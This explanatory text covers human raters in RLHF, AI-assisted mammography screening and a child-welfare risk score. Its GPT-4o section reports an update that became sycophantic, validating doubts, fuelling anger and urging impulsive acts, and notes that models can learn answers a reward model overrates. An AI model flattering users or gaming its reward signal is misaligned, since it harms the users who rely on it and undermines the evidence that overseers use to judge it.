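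Contractors who produced training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, which OpenAI hired from the same suppliers without a screening test, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. Ouyang and colleagues considered these rates quite high for such a complex task, and researchers in an earlier project on summaries had agreed with each other about as often. To save money, OpenAI had only one person make most comparisons, so it usually couldn't tell which ones a second person would have judged differently.

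### From comparisons to a reward

Reinforcement learning requires a score for every answer the model tries out, which is far more than 40 people can rate. OpenAI therefore trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the contractors' preferences. It takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, the reward r. The difference between two rewards determines how likely a contractor is to prefer one answer to the other:

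P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. For each comparison, training tries to reduce the pairwise loss:

loss = −ln σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5. It then predicts a σ(1.5 − 0.5), or about 73%, chance that a contractor prefers A. If the contractor does prefer A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the contractor prefers B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. In both cases, training raises the score of the preferred answer relative to the other. The size of this adjustment is proportional to the probability the model gave to the judgement the contractor didn't make, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so the less likely judgement changes the model almost three times as much.

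Ranking four answers produces six pairs, and ranking nine produces 36. OpenAI averaged the loss over all the pairs from one request and processed them together, because the reward model overfitted when it treated them as separate examples. The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so the zero point is arbitrary. OpenAI set it so that the example answers the contractors had written scored zero on average.

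The loss uses only the order of the answers, not how much better the contractor thought the first answer was or why. Other developers have also discarded such information. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that Anthropic, another AI company, once asked raters to show how strongly they preferred an answer on an eight-point scale, but reduced the result to a choice between two answers for training.

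### How the reward trained the model

In the last stage, OpenAI used about 31,000 customer requests without any human labels. The language model wrote an answer to each, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation made high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model is only an approximation of the contractors, and a language model can learn to write answers that it overrates. To limit this, OpenAI subtracted a penalty for moving too far from the model that had imitated the contractors' own writing:

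adjusted reward = r − β ln(new probability of the answer / old probability), with β = 0.02

If the model has become 1,000 times as likely to give an answer, the penalty is 0.02 × ln 1,000, or about 0.14. This would reduce a reward of 1.5 to 1.36. OpenAI also mixed in some of the original next-word training, because the model otherwise got worse at tasks such as translation.

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. When the models were the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to answer. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on tests of social bias.

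Contractors who supplied the training data also judged InstructGPT's answers, so the model might have learned only their tastes. But a second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often. In another test, reward models correctly predicted the preferences of contractors whose ratings they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. These results suggest that the preferences were not peculiar to individuals, though all the contractors came from the same two suppliers.

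The contractors' influence also had unintended effects. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came from their instruction to contractors to reward humility about what one knows. Contractors who follow this instruction judge each answer reasonably, but they cannot see the pattern that thousands of such judgements produce in the model's answers.

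### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

ChatGPT's users can rate answers too, by pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI used these ratings to help train an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic: its answers were geared towards pleasing users at the expense of honesty or the users' own interests. They validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

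OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

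An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on the users' signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has a weight of 90% and the users' signal 10%, the frank answer wins by 0.76 to 0.54. If the two have equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60. The users' ratings are the same in both cases, and each accurately reflects what that user liked.

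OpenAI blamed the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only in part. The update also changed how the model used its memory of users and newer data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first statement, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Users may well like an answer and later regret acting on it, but a thumbs-up records only their initial reaction.

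Users were also rating answers to their own questions, and sometimes praise for their own ideas, whereas InstructGPT's contractors mostly rated answers to strangers' questions. Lambert describes an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the reply, given the risk of sycophancy.

Before the release, some of the experienced model designers who talk to each new version for OpenAI said that this one "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy did not come up explicitly in this testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Automated evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version so that the company can compare their reactions, and those users seemed to like it. OpenAI went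 ahead with the release and later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test was poor protection against this mistake because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to get thumbs-up ratings should do well on such a test even if its answers are bad for people. The testers' vague unease was more useful here because it didn't depend on the ratings the model had been trained to improve.

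OpenAI promised several changes afterwards:

- problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can formally block a release, even if they are hard to measure and the A/B tests look good
- evaluations for sycophancy become part of the release process
- some updates get an optional "alpha" phase, in which interested users give direct feedback before the launch
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

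The first of these matters most for the testers because it makes their unease a possible reason to stop a release. This brings their work closer to an approval gate, though OpenAI still makes the decision.

### What a rater has no say in

Even before the reform, GPT-4o's testers commented on a specific release that OpenAI could still hold back. Contractors and users who only rate answers have a less direct part in release decisions.

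Raters don't choose what they are asked to judge. OpenAI's contractors wrote some prompts for the earliest versions of InstructGPT and could skip unclear ones, but they mostly judged material that OpenAI gave them, by criteria that OpenAI set. ChatGPT's users write their own requests, but the thumbs-up button doesn't specify whether it means that the answer is correct, useful or pleasant. Their ratings helped to determine whether ChatGPT would agree with people more often, although nobody asked them whether it should.

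Raters also cannot give reasons that the developer has to follow or answer. Anthropic's early interface let raters add notes to a conversation, but training used only their choices. *EnGRICH* (2026) is a partial exception because it turns people's written criticisms of answers into reusable criteria, which then help to train an AI judge on examples that nobody has criticised in writing. The developer still decides how to use the criticisms, and a language model wrote the reference criteria from points that people had made.

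Raters also can't identify a particular case that their rating affects. The answers that InstructGPT's contractors ranked were training examples, and a ChatGPT user who presses thumbs-down has already read the bad answer. The rating may slightly change later answers to people the rater will never meet. By contrast, a radiologist who corrects a report knows which patient benefits, and volunteers whose ratings decide whether a note appears on a social network at least know which note they are judging.

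Finally, a rater cannot stop a deployment. If InstructGPT's contractors had ranked all its answers last, OpenAI would have had a good reason not to release it, but no obligation to hold it back. Bad ratings can contribute to a reversal, but only as evidence for whoever makes the decision. User feedback was among the signals OpenAI monitored in the two days before it withdrew the GPT-4o update.

A single click can be both feedback and a decision, as when a programmer approves a coding agent's action and the approval also becomes training data. Feedback is evaluation-only when no action waits for it or stops because of it.

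### Labels, concepts and corrections

In older branches of machine learning, people help with training in ways other than ranking answers. Natarajan and colleagues distinguish three, which the hospital's bleeding detector can illustrate.

In active learning, the software selects the examples it is least certain about for a person to label. It might send a radiologist the scans to which it gives a 50% chance of bleeding. Ten such labels may improve the software more than a hundred on scans it already classifies well, which saves experts' time. But the software controls which scans the radiologist sees, and Natarajan and colleagues object that the approach assumes people prefer "acting as efficient labeling machines".

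In machine teaching, the expert contributes knowledge as well as labels. A radiologist could break the task into simpler concepts, such as the location and shape of a bright area, or supply a rule for telling blood from calcium deposits. Some methods turn such rules into constraints on what the model can learn, which is useful when there are few examples. The radiologist's reasons also affect the model more than they would through a ranking, because training has to take the rule into account for every scan it applies to.

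In interactive machine learning, the person and the software share control. The radiologist might redraw the outline of a bleed, see how the detector's other outlines change, and correct the detector again. Natarajan and colleagues want developers to judge such systems by how fair and explainable they are and whether their stated confidence is accurate, as well as by their error rates.

RLHF is closest to active learning, except that a chatbot's developer usually takes the requests from users instead of choosing the ones the model is most uncertain about. Moving towards the other two methods would help raters see what they are changing, but it would not give them a say in whether the hospital uses the finished detector or in what the detector reports about a patient.

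### How far AI had replaced raters by 2026

Lambert estimates in *Lecture 7* that collecting one preference from a person costs $1 to $10 or more, while one from a language model costs less than a cent. The model is also much faster, so a developer can try out far more ideas.

Anthropic introduced the best-known AI feedback method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. People write a list of principles, such as that an answer should be truthful and not encourage violence. A model then criticises and rewrites its own answers using the principles, and trains on the rewritten versions. In the second stage, a model reads two answers and a principle and picks the answer that better fits the principle. These choices replace the contractors' rankings, and the rest of the training is the same as in RLHF. According to Lambert, AI feedback has since become a default method.

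Some tasks need no judge at all. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run tests on computer code. For tasks between these extremes, developers now often use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular request. Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who asks for five obscure artefacts from different cultures. The rubric requires exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and also asks for engaging language. An AI judge scores each criterion. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward as a weighted sum:

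r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

Here s is the score on a criterion and w is its weight. If the number of artefacts and their variety each have a weight of 5 and engaging language has a weight of 2, a correct but dull answer earns 10 points out of 12. Unlike the single number from InstructGPT's reward model, this total can be broken down by criterion to show where the answer lost points. But a model can also write the rubric. *JudgmentBench* (2026) notes that much research assumes rubrics generated from reference answers are about as informative as expert-written ones.

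The Chinese company DeepSeek has gone particularly far in replacing human raters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the company stopped using conventional reward models, which need extensive human ratings. Programs check answers to tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the language model itself judges answers against rubrics, and training improves its writing and its judging at the same time. DeepSeek reports better performance with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". One worry is that the model has the same blind spots when it judges as when it writes, and Lambert cites evidence that language models favour their own answers over those of other models.

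People are still part of the process. According to Lambert, AI has largely taken over writing example answers, but the evidence is mixed on whether it can replace human preferences. Academic studies have often found AI preferences about as good as human ones, but leading developers still treat their human preference data as an advantage over competitors. Some researchers send the hardest comparisons to people and the rest to a model. Nobody outside the companies knows the exact proportions of human and AI data used for the latest models. Lambert's forecast that AI feedback will never fully replace human data is bold, given how little human data DeepSeek says it needed.

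Lambert's rule of thumb is that human ratings are noisier but less biased than AI ratings. Human raters make different mistakes, many of which cancel out. An AI judge that favours long answers will do so consistently, and a model trained on its ratings will learn to write long answers.

### Whether rating counts as involvement

Raters arguably have real influence. Forty contractors helped make a small model more popular than one over a hundred times its size. If they had split the 33,000 prompts used to train the reward model equally, each would have handled about 800. Few officials can affect so many people with so little work. A single thumbs-up from a user matters much less, because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI. Together, though, such ratings seem to have helped change how the model responded to all of them.

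Whether this influence belongs to the raters is a separate question. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that their judgements can have:

- In the extension model, raters apply the designers' preferences to cases the designers have no time for. If the designers disagree with a rating, they have no reason not to overrule it.
- In the evidence model, raters provide independent information, for example about whether an answer is true or whether a community would find it offensive. Designers who ignore it are being irrational.
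- In the authority model, raters are entitled to settle a question because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", which has to be representative of the public and whose decisions the designers have agreed to respect.

Coyne places InstructGPT in the first group. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions, chose contractors who agreed with them and acknowledged that they were "aligning to our preferences". Anthropic's early work was closer to the second, because it mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Coyne recommends the third for politically contested questions, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on a disputed election. An existing method, Collective Constitutional AI, partly follows this approach by having a representative outside group choose the principles, which an AI then applies.

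The case against calling this involvement seems stronger in the first two roles, because raters can change the model without being able to choose how. The GPT-4o update is the clearest example. Users' ratings probably helped make the model sycophantic, but no user could have known their ratings would have this effect, or used the same button to object to it. People who help decide something should at least know what is being decided. The authority model could meet this standard, but only if the developer accepts even unwelcome results.

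The difference also affects who is to blame. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company advertises its raters' independent judgement while keeping control of the result, so that the raters appear to share responsibility for harm. InstructGPT's contractors could not see where an answer would go or stop it from going there, so there is little reason to blame them if it caused harm.

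Replacing raters with AI therefore removes less human oversight than it might seem to, because the raters were never in a position to oversee anything. However, a developer could lose independent evidence of what people think of its model. The principles and rubrics that replace the ratings still reflect somebody's judgement, but it may be that of a few employees or of the model itself.

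## Breast cancer screening in which software decides how many radiologists look

Breast cancer screening programmes take breast X-rays, called mammograms, of women who mostly have no symptoms. A radiologist reads each mammogram and helps decide whether the clinic calls the woman back for more tests or tells her that it found nothing suspicious. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, but many countries are short of breast radiologists. A Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), tested whether software can pick out the mammograms that need only one reader.

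### One reader or two

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the ordinary procedure in the trial's region. Two radiologists read each mammogram in turn, and the second can see the first one's assessment. They can refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman. According to a meta-analysis cited in the paper, double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one more cancer for every 2,300 extra readings.

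In the trial's AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 before anyone read it. The score is more like a rank than a probability, because it is calibrated to put about a tenth of mammograms at each level.

| Risk score | Radiologists | What they see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 7 | One | The score |
| 8 or 9 | One | The score, then marks around suspicious areas |
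| 10 | Two | The score, then the marks |
| Highest 1% of all scores | Two | The same, plus a flag. Their instructions are to recall the woman unless the finding is obviously a false alarm |

Readers first looked at the images without the marks, which gave them a chance to find a tumour on their own, and switched the marks on at the end. But they knew the overall score from the start. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that this was meant to create a "beneficial bias", so that readers would raise fewer false alarms over low-risk mammograms and miss fewer cancers in high-risk ones. This is close to the anchoring that Sterz and colleagues warn about, and whether it helps depends on how often the score is right.

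*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Cases with a high enough AI score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged them.

In MASAI, the software sorted mammograms without human approval, but a radiologist read every mammogram and radiologists made every decision to recall. A radiologist reading alone could also ask for a consensus meeting when in doubt, so the software set a minimum number of readers, not a maximum. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

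### Fewer readings, more cancers

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in southwest Sweden, and 172 declined to take part. After a radiographer took the images, the clinic's image archive randomly assigned each remaining woman to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. The radiologists knew the assignments, unlike the women and the radiographers, so they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

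The results below come from Hernström and colleagues, except the last three rows, which come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | With AI | Ordinary double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
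| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom the clinic cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of readings fell by 44.2%, because only 7.2% of mammograms in the AI group scored 10 and automatically got a second reader. This figure measures readings rather than working time, so the percentage of time saved could be higher or lower.

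Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with almost no increase in false positives. Although they were instructed to recall nearly all women with scores in the highest 1%, they recalled only 38.9% of them. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists need to make the final decision, because recalling everyone with a high score would have caused many more false alarms.

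Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, mostly small and with no spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not grown into the surrounding tissue. Some cancers would never cause harm, and finding them exposes women to unnecessary treatment. It is therefore reassuring that the AI group had no more low-grade ductal in situ cancers than the other group, although it had nine more of intermediate grade.

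The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and either before the next one or within two years. The trial aimed to show that AI support would not raise this rate by more than 20%. The rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, and the 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18 ruled out an increase that large. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the result as "Fewer missed cancer cases". The AI group did have fewer interval cancers, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, calls it non-significant.

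The rates correspond to about 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced before the next screening. Finding them early may still spare women harsher treatment or save lives, but these results can't show how often. The rise in sensitivity can't show this either, because finding a harmless cancer at screening raises sensitivity as much as finding a dangerous one.

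The trial also tested the sorting, the visible scores and the marks together, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

### When to hand over a case

MASAI's software handed some mammograms to a second radiologist. In full deferral, it would settle the rest without any radiologist at all. The general rule is to hand over a case if the AI's expected loss is greater than the person's expected loss plus the cost of asking:

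hand over case x if L_AI(x) > L_person(x) + c

Here L_AI(x) and L_person(x) are the average harm from the AI's and the person's mistakes on cases like x. A missed cancer can count as more harm than a false alarm. The term c accounts for the person's time and any delay, in the same units as the harm. An AI agent faces the same trade-off when it decides whether to interrupt its user with a question.

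In an invented set of 1,000 cases, every mistake carries a penalty of 1 and asking the person carries a penalty of 0.03, so about 33 questions count as much as one mistake.

| Type of case | Number | AI's error rate | Person's error rate | Comparison | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 700 | 1% | 2% | 0.01 < 0.02 + 0.03 | AI |
| Doubtful | 200 | 10% | 5% | 0.10 > 0.05 + 0.03 | Person |
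| Hard | 100 | 40% | 15% | 0.40 > 0.15 + 0.03 | Person |

The three arrangements then compare as follows.

| | Mistakes | Cost of asking | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 7 + 20 + 40 = 67 | 0 | 67 |
| Person alone | 14 + 10 + 15 = 39 | 30 | 69 |
| Deferral | 7 + 10 + 15 = 32 | 9 | 41 |

Deferral produces fewer mistakes than the person alone because the AI is better at the clear cases. If the person were slightly better at those too, the rule would still leave them to the AI, and the hospital would accept a few more mistakes to save time. If the penalty for asking the person were 0.06 instead of 0.03, the doubtful cases would also stay with the AI, because its error rate of 0.10 is less than the person's 0.05 plus the 0.06 penalty.

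In practice nobody knows these error rates in advance, so researchers train software to estimate whether it or the expert will do better. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, divide the system into a classifier, which gives an answer, and a rejector, which decides whether to use that answer or ask the expert. Training treats "defer" as one more possible answer and tries to minimise the average loss, counting the classifier's loss on the cases the system keeps and the expert's loss on the cases it hands over. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) splits the expert's loss into an error and an additional penalty, which can represent the burden of asking the expert. It also notes that the training data has to include the expert's answers as well as the correct ones, and many hospitals will have few cases with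 both.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) extends the method to several experts with limited time. If a system didn't account for those limits, it could send every hard case to the best radiologist, who might be unable to keep up.

MASAI's rule was much simpler. It applied one threshold to a risk score and did not estimate how well a particular radiologist would do on a particular mammogram.

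### Whether the radiologist should see the AI's answer

Deferral gives each case to either the AI or the person. Many medical AI tools instead show their answer to a doctor who decides every case. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists examined chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients and estimated the probability of various abnormalities. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither.

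Many of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of a radiologist's judgement and the AI's prediction would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

The AI's predictions brought the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to its own, but did not improve their accuracy on average. Access to the clinical history, which the AI never used, did improve accuracy, reducing the radiologists' deviation from the specialists' answer by 4%. Radiologists were also about 4% slower when they had the AI's advice.

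Gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others, so the average does not show either. Radiologists did better with the AI's advice when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and worse when it was uncertain. The advice also helped when they had been unsure themselves, and made them do worse when they had already been confident that nothing was wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern by two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement, which the paper calls automation neglect and treats as the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, even though the AI had looked at the same X-ray. The model that best fits their behaviour is roughly

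reported log-odds = 0.26 × AI's evidence + 0.88 × radiologist's own log-odds

where log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that an abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability at 20%, and the AI's prediction, taken by itself, would multiply the odds by four. If the AI has noticed something entirely new, the radiologist should move to 50%. If it has only reacted to a shadow that the radiologist already took into account, the estimate should stay at 20%. According to the formula, the radiologist moves to about 30% in both cases, which is too little in one and too much in the other.

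More advice therefore doesn't always help, and Agarwal and colleagues worked out who should handle each case. For every level of the AI's prediction, they compared the AI alone, the radiologist alone and the radiologist with AI advice, and chose the option with the lowest value of

m × V + C

Here V is the expected harm from wrong decisions, measured in missed diagnoses, m is the dollar cost of one missed diagnosis, and C is the cost of the radiologist's time. That time cost $10 per patient, with or without advice. The formula adds a third option to the deferral rule.

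In Agarwal and colleagues' analysis of one abnormality, airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a miss costs enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. This division would reduce harm and save $4.90 of radiologist time per patient compared with having a radiologist read everything unaided. They write that radiologists should work "next to as opposed to with AI". One of them, Pranav Rajpurkar, has also joined the cardiologist Eric Topol in arguing for such a division, as Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* reports.

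This conclusion applies to radiologists as they behaved in the experiment. If they combined the evidence correctly, far more cases should go to a radiologist with AI advice. Almost half of the radiologists (48%) improved with the advice, and training might raise that share. They had seen only fifty examples of the AI's output before starting, although about 60% had used other AI tools. The experiment also used past cases, and a group of specialists can all be wrong.

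MASAI's radiologists did well even though they saw AI scores on every mammogram. But the trial compared one or two readers using AI with two readers without it, and no group had the sorting without the advice. The radiologists might have done even better without seeing the scores. Or the marks may have helped more than a bare probability because they showed the radiologists where to look. The radiologists may also have learned how far to trust the software from the test results of women they recalled.

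### Rules that people write in advance

If a hospital doesn't trust the software to sort the cases, people can set the rules for sorting them. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) propose that, before a system goes into use, people write rules for where the AI may act alone. This conditional delegation is a form of what Baum and Laux call anticipatory correction. It suits tasks with fairly minor decisions, but too many for people to review each one.

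Lai and colleagues tested the idea on abusive online comments. They recruited 240 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and asked each to choose at least ten keywords. The system would report a comment only if it contained one of the keywords and the AI judged it toxic. Participants could search for a word, see how the AI had judged the comments containing it, and decide whether to trust the AI on those comments. A comparison group wrote simpler rules, without an AI, that reported every comment containing a keyword.

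The combination can use words that would be useless as simple rules. Lai and colleagues found that the AI was good at distinguishing personal attacks from ordinary uses of "you", so a person can let it handle comments containing that word, even though a rule that reported all of them would be absurd.

The AI was trained on Wikipedia comments. On other Wikipedia comments, the participants' rules made its reports more precise, meaning that a larger share of the reported comments were toxic. The rules and the AI together did better than both the AI alone and the simple keyword rules, so they achieved complementarity. On Reddit comments, whose language was less like the AI's training data, the participants' rules still improved on the AI alone but did not beat the simple rules. Showing participants the words the AI relied on most made their rules perform slightly worse on Reddit, perhaps because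 it led them to pick common swear words that Reddit users also use in harmless comments.

These results show that even people with little experience of moderation can find areas where an AI is fairly reliable. But precision doesn't account for the toxic comments that no rule covers. That may be acceptable for volunteer moderators who can't deal with everything anyway, but a screening programme has to measure what it misses. A clinic that let software read alone only for, say, women without symptoms or a history of breast cancer would still need to know how many cancers the software misses among them.

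### Where the division of labour can fail

The deferral rule treats the person's error rates as fixed, but they may change when the person sees only difficult cases. Suppose that the person in the example gets tired of doubtful and hard cases, and their error rates on these double to 10% and 30%. Deferral then leads to 7 + 20 + 30 = 57 mistakes and a total loss of 66, hardly better than the AI's 67. The person made only 39 mistakes when they also saw the clear cases. A rule that still used the old error rates would keep sending the person the doubtful cases, although the AI would now do just as well on them without taking up the person's time.

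The change could also be for the better. A radiologist with half as many mammograms to read can spend longer on each, and may look harder at one that is likely to show cancer. In MASAI, the increase in cancers found rose from 20% among the first 80,000 women to 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the software and come to trust it more, though chance could also explain some of the rise. More trust is useful only while the software is reliable, since doctors can fail to notice when its advice is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues base their estimates on radiologists who saw an ordinary mixture of cases. They acknowledge that radiologists may expect something different from cases that a system has selected, and leave this for later research.

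Deferral also depends on the AI's estimate of its own error rate. If the AI in the example estimated its error rate on hard cases at 5% when it was really 40%, it would keep all of them without requesting help, since 0.05 is less than 0.18. It would make 40 mistakes where the person would have made 15.

Lai and colleagues found a real case of such overconfidence. Only 58% of the Reddit comments that their model rated as at least 93% likely to be toxic were in fact toxic. When they tried a version of the model in a Reddit community, the moderators asked them to shut it down because of its many false alarms. A stricter threshold does not solve this problem if the model is confidently wrong about unfamiliar material, which is one reason to have people check where the model works.

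Mistakes are hardest to notice in cases that the software wrongly scores as low risk. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same version of Transpara, in which 87% to 90% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening received the top score of 10, but only 45% of interval cancers did. The software is therefore less likely to send a case to a second reader when the cancer is of the kind that radiologists are most likely to miss. Updating the software may not help much. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian screening data, found that a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, while the figure for interval cancers stayed at about 45%.

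A second reader would not have found all of these cancers, because many interval cancers are not clearly visible at the previous screening. According to Lång and colleagues, about 20% to 30% of them show highly suspicious signs in hindsight. MASAI also had at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and its final results make a large increase in interval cancers unlikely. But only one radiologist reads a mammogram that scores 3, knowing that the software rated it low-risk. The bias that is meant to prevent false alarms could then make the radiologist more likely to dismiss a faint tumour, whereas if the software cleared such mammograms automatically, no radiologist would see them.

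A clinic could have radiologists check a random sample of the cases that the software classifies as easy. In the example, a 5% sample of the 700 clear cases would contain 35 cases and, on average, about a third of one mistake. The clinic would have to check thousands of easy cases to measure the error rate reliably. It would also need a way to find out which of those women had cancer, because a second radiologist may miss the same tumour. The MASAI trial followed women for at least two years to see which of them developed cancer.

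## Child-protection staff who see a risk score before deciding

Unlike radiologists in a screening trial, child-protection workers seldom learn for certain whether a decision was correct. If they leave a family alone, maltreatment may stay hidden, and if they investigate, nobody can know what would have happened if they had not. This makes it hard to judge whether a worker was right to disagree with a risk score, but several American studies have found indirect ways to do it.

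### From a phone call to a decision

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone calls the county's hotline about a child, a call screener takes down the allegation and can look up the family in county records, which include past child-welfare cases, criminal history and use of public services. The records hold hundreds of data items, too many to use systematically on every call. The tool condenses them into a score from 1 to 20, and the screener decides whether the county should investigate.

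The county can choose whether to investigate mainly in cases of possible neglect, truancy or drug use by parents, because state law requires it to investigate reports of physical or sexual abuse. The National Criminal Justice Association (NCJA) reports that Erin Dalton, the county's director of human services, thinks nobody should have to make 14,000 to 16,000 such decisions a year on very imperfect information.

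The first version of the tool predicted whether each child would enter foster care and whether someone would report the child again. The screener saw only the highest of these scores. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), a report on the method, gives the example of two children who score 12 and 7 for foster care, and 15 and 11 for another report. The screener would see 15, although neither child scored above 12 for foster care. If a child's foster-care score was 18 or more, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, but the screener could still close it with a supervisor's approval.

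A second version, which predicts only foster care, replaced the first in late 2018. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) describes the rules that applied from October 2019.

| Score and ages | What the screener sees | What happens unless a supervisor overrides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 or more, with any child aged 16 or under | "High-Risk Protocol" | The county investigates |
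| 12 or less, with all children aged 7 or over | "Low-Risk Protocol" | The county does not investigate |
| Anything else | The number | No default, the screener decides |

A screener can follow the default alone but needs a second person's approval to depart from it. The approval gate therefore applies to the human's disagreement rather than the machine's output. Staff still departed from the default often. In the first year of these rules, the county investigated about 82% of high-risk cases and 19% of low-risk ones, so nearly a fifth of decisions in each group went against the default.

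The tool is still in use, according to Allegheny County's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The page describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, but the model predicts placement in foster care, which also depends on the agency's decisions.

### When the screen displayed the wrong score

During the tool's first years, a fault in its database queries replaced some facts about families with zeros, so some of the scores shown to screeners were wrong. Creating such errors for an experiment would be unethical, but De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the accident to test whether screeners followed the wrong scores.

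The researchers recalculated the score each case should have had and compared it with the one on the screen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017, all cases in which the screener had a real choice. If two cases both displayed a 13 but one should have displayed an 18, a screener who simply followed the number would be equally likely to investigate either.

When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, the screeners investigated almost 60% of the cases whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. They seem to have had good reasons, because investigators later opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in the first group, compared with 15% in the second. The investigators worked for the same agency as the screeners, so this check is not fully independent, but it makes it unlikely that the screeners were just lucky.

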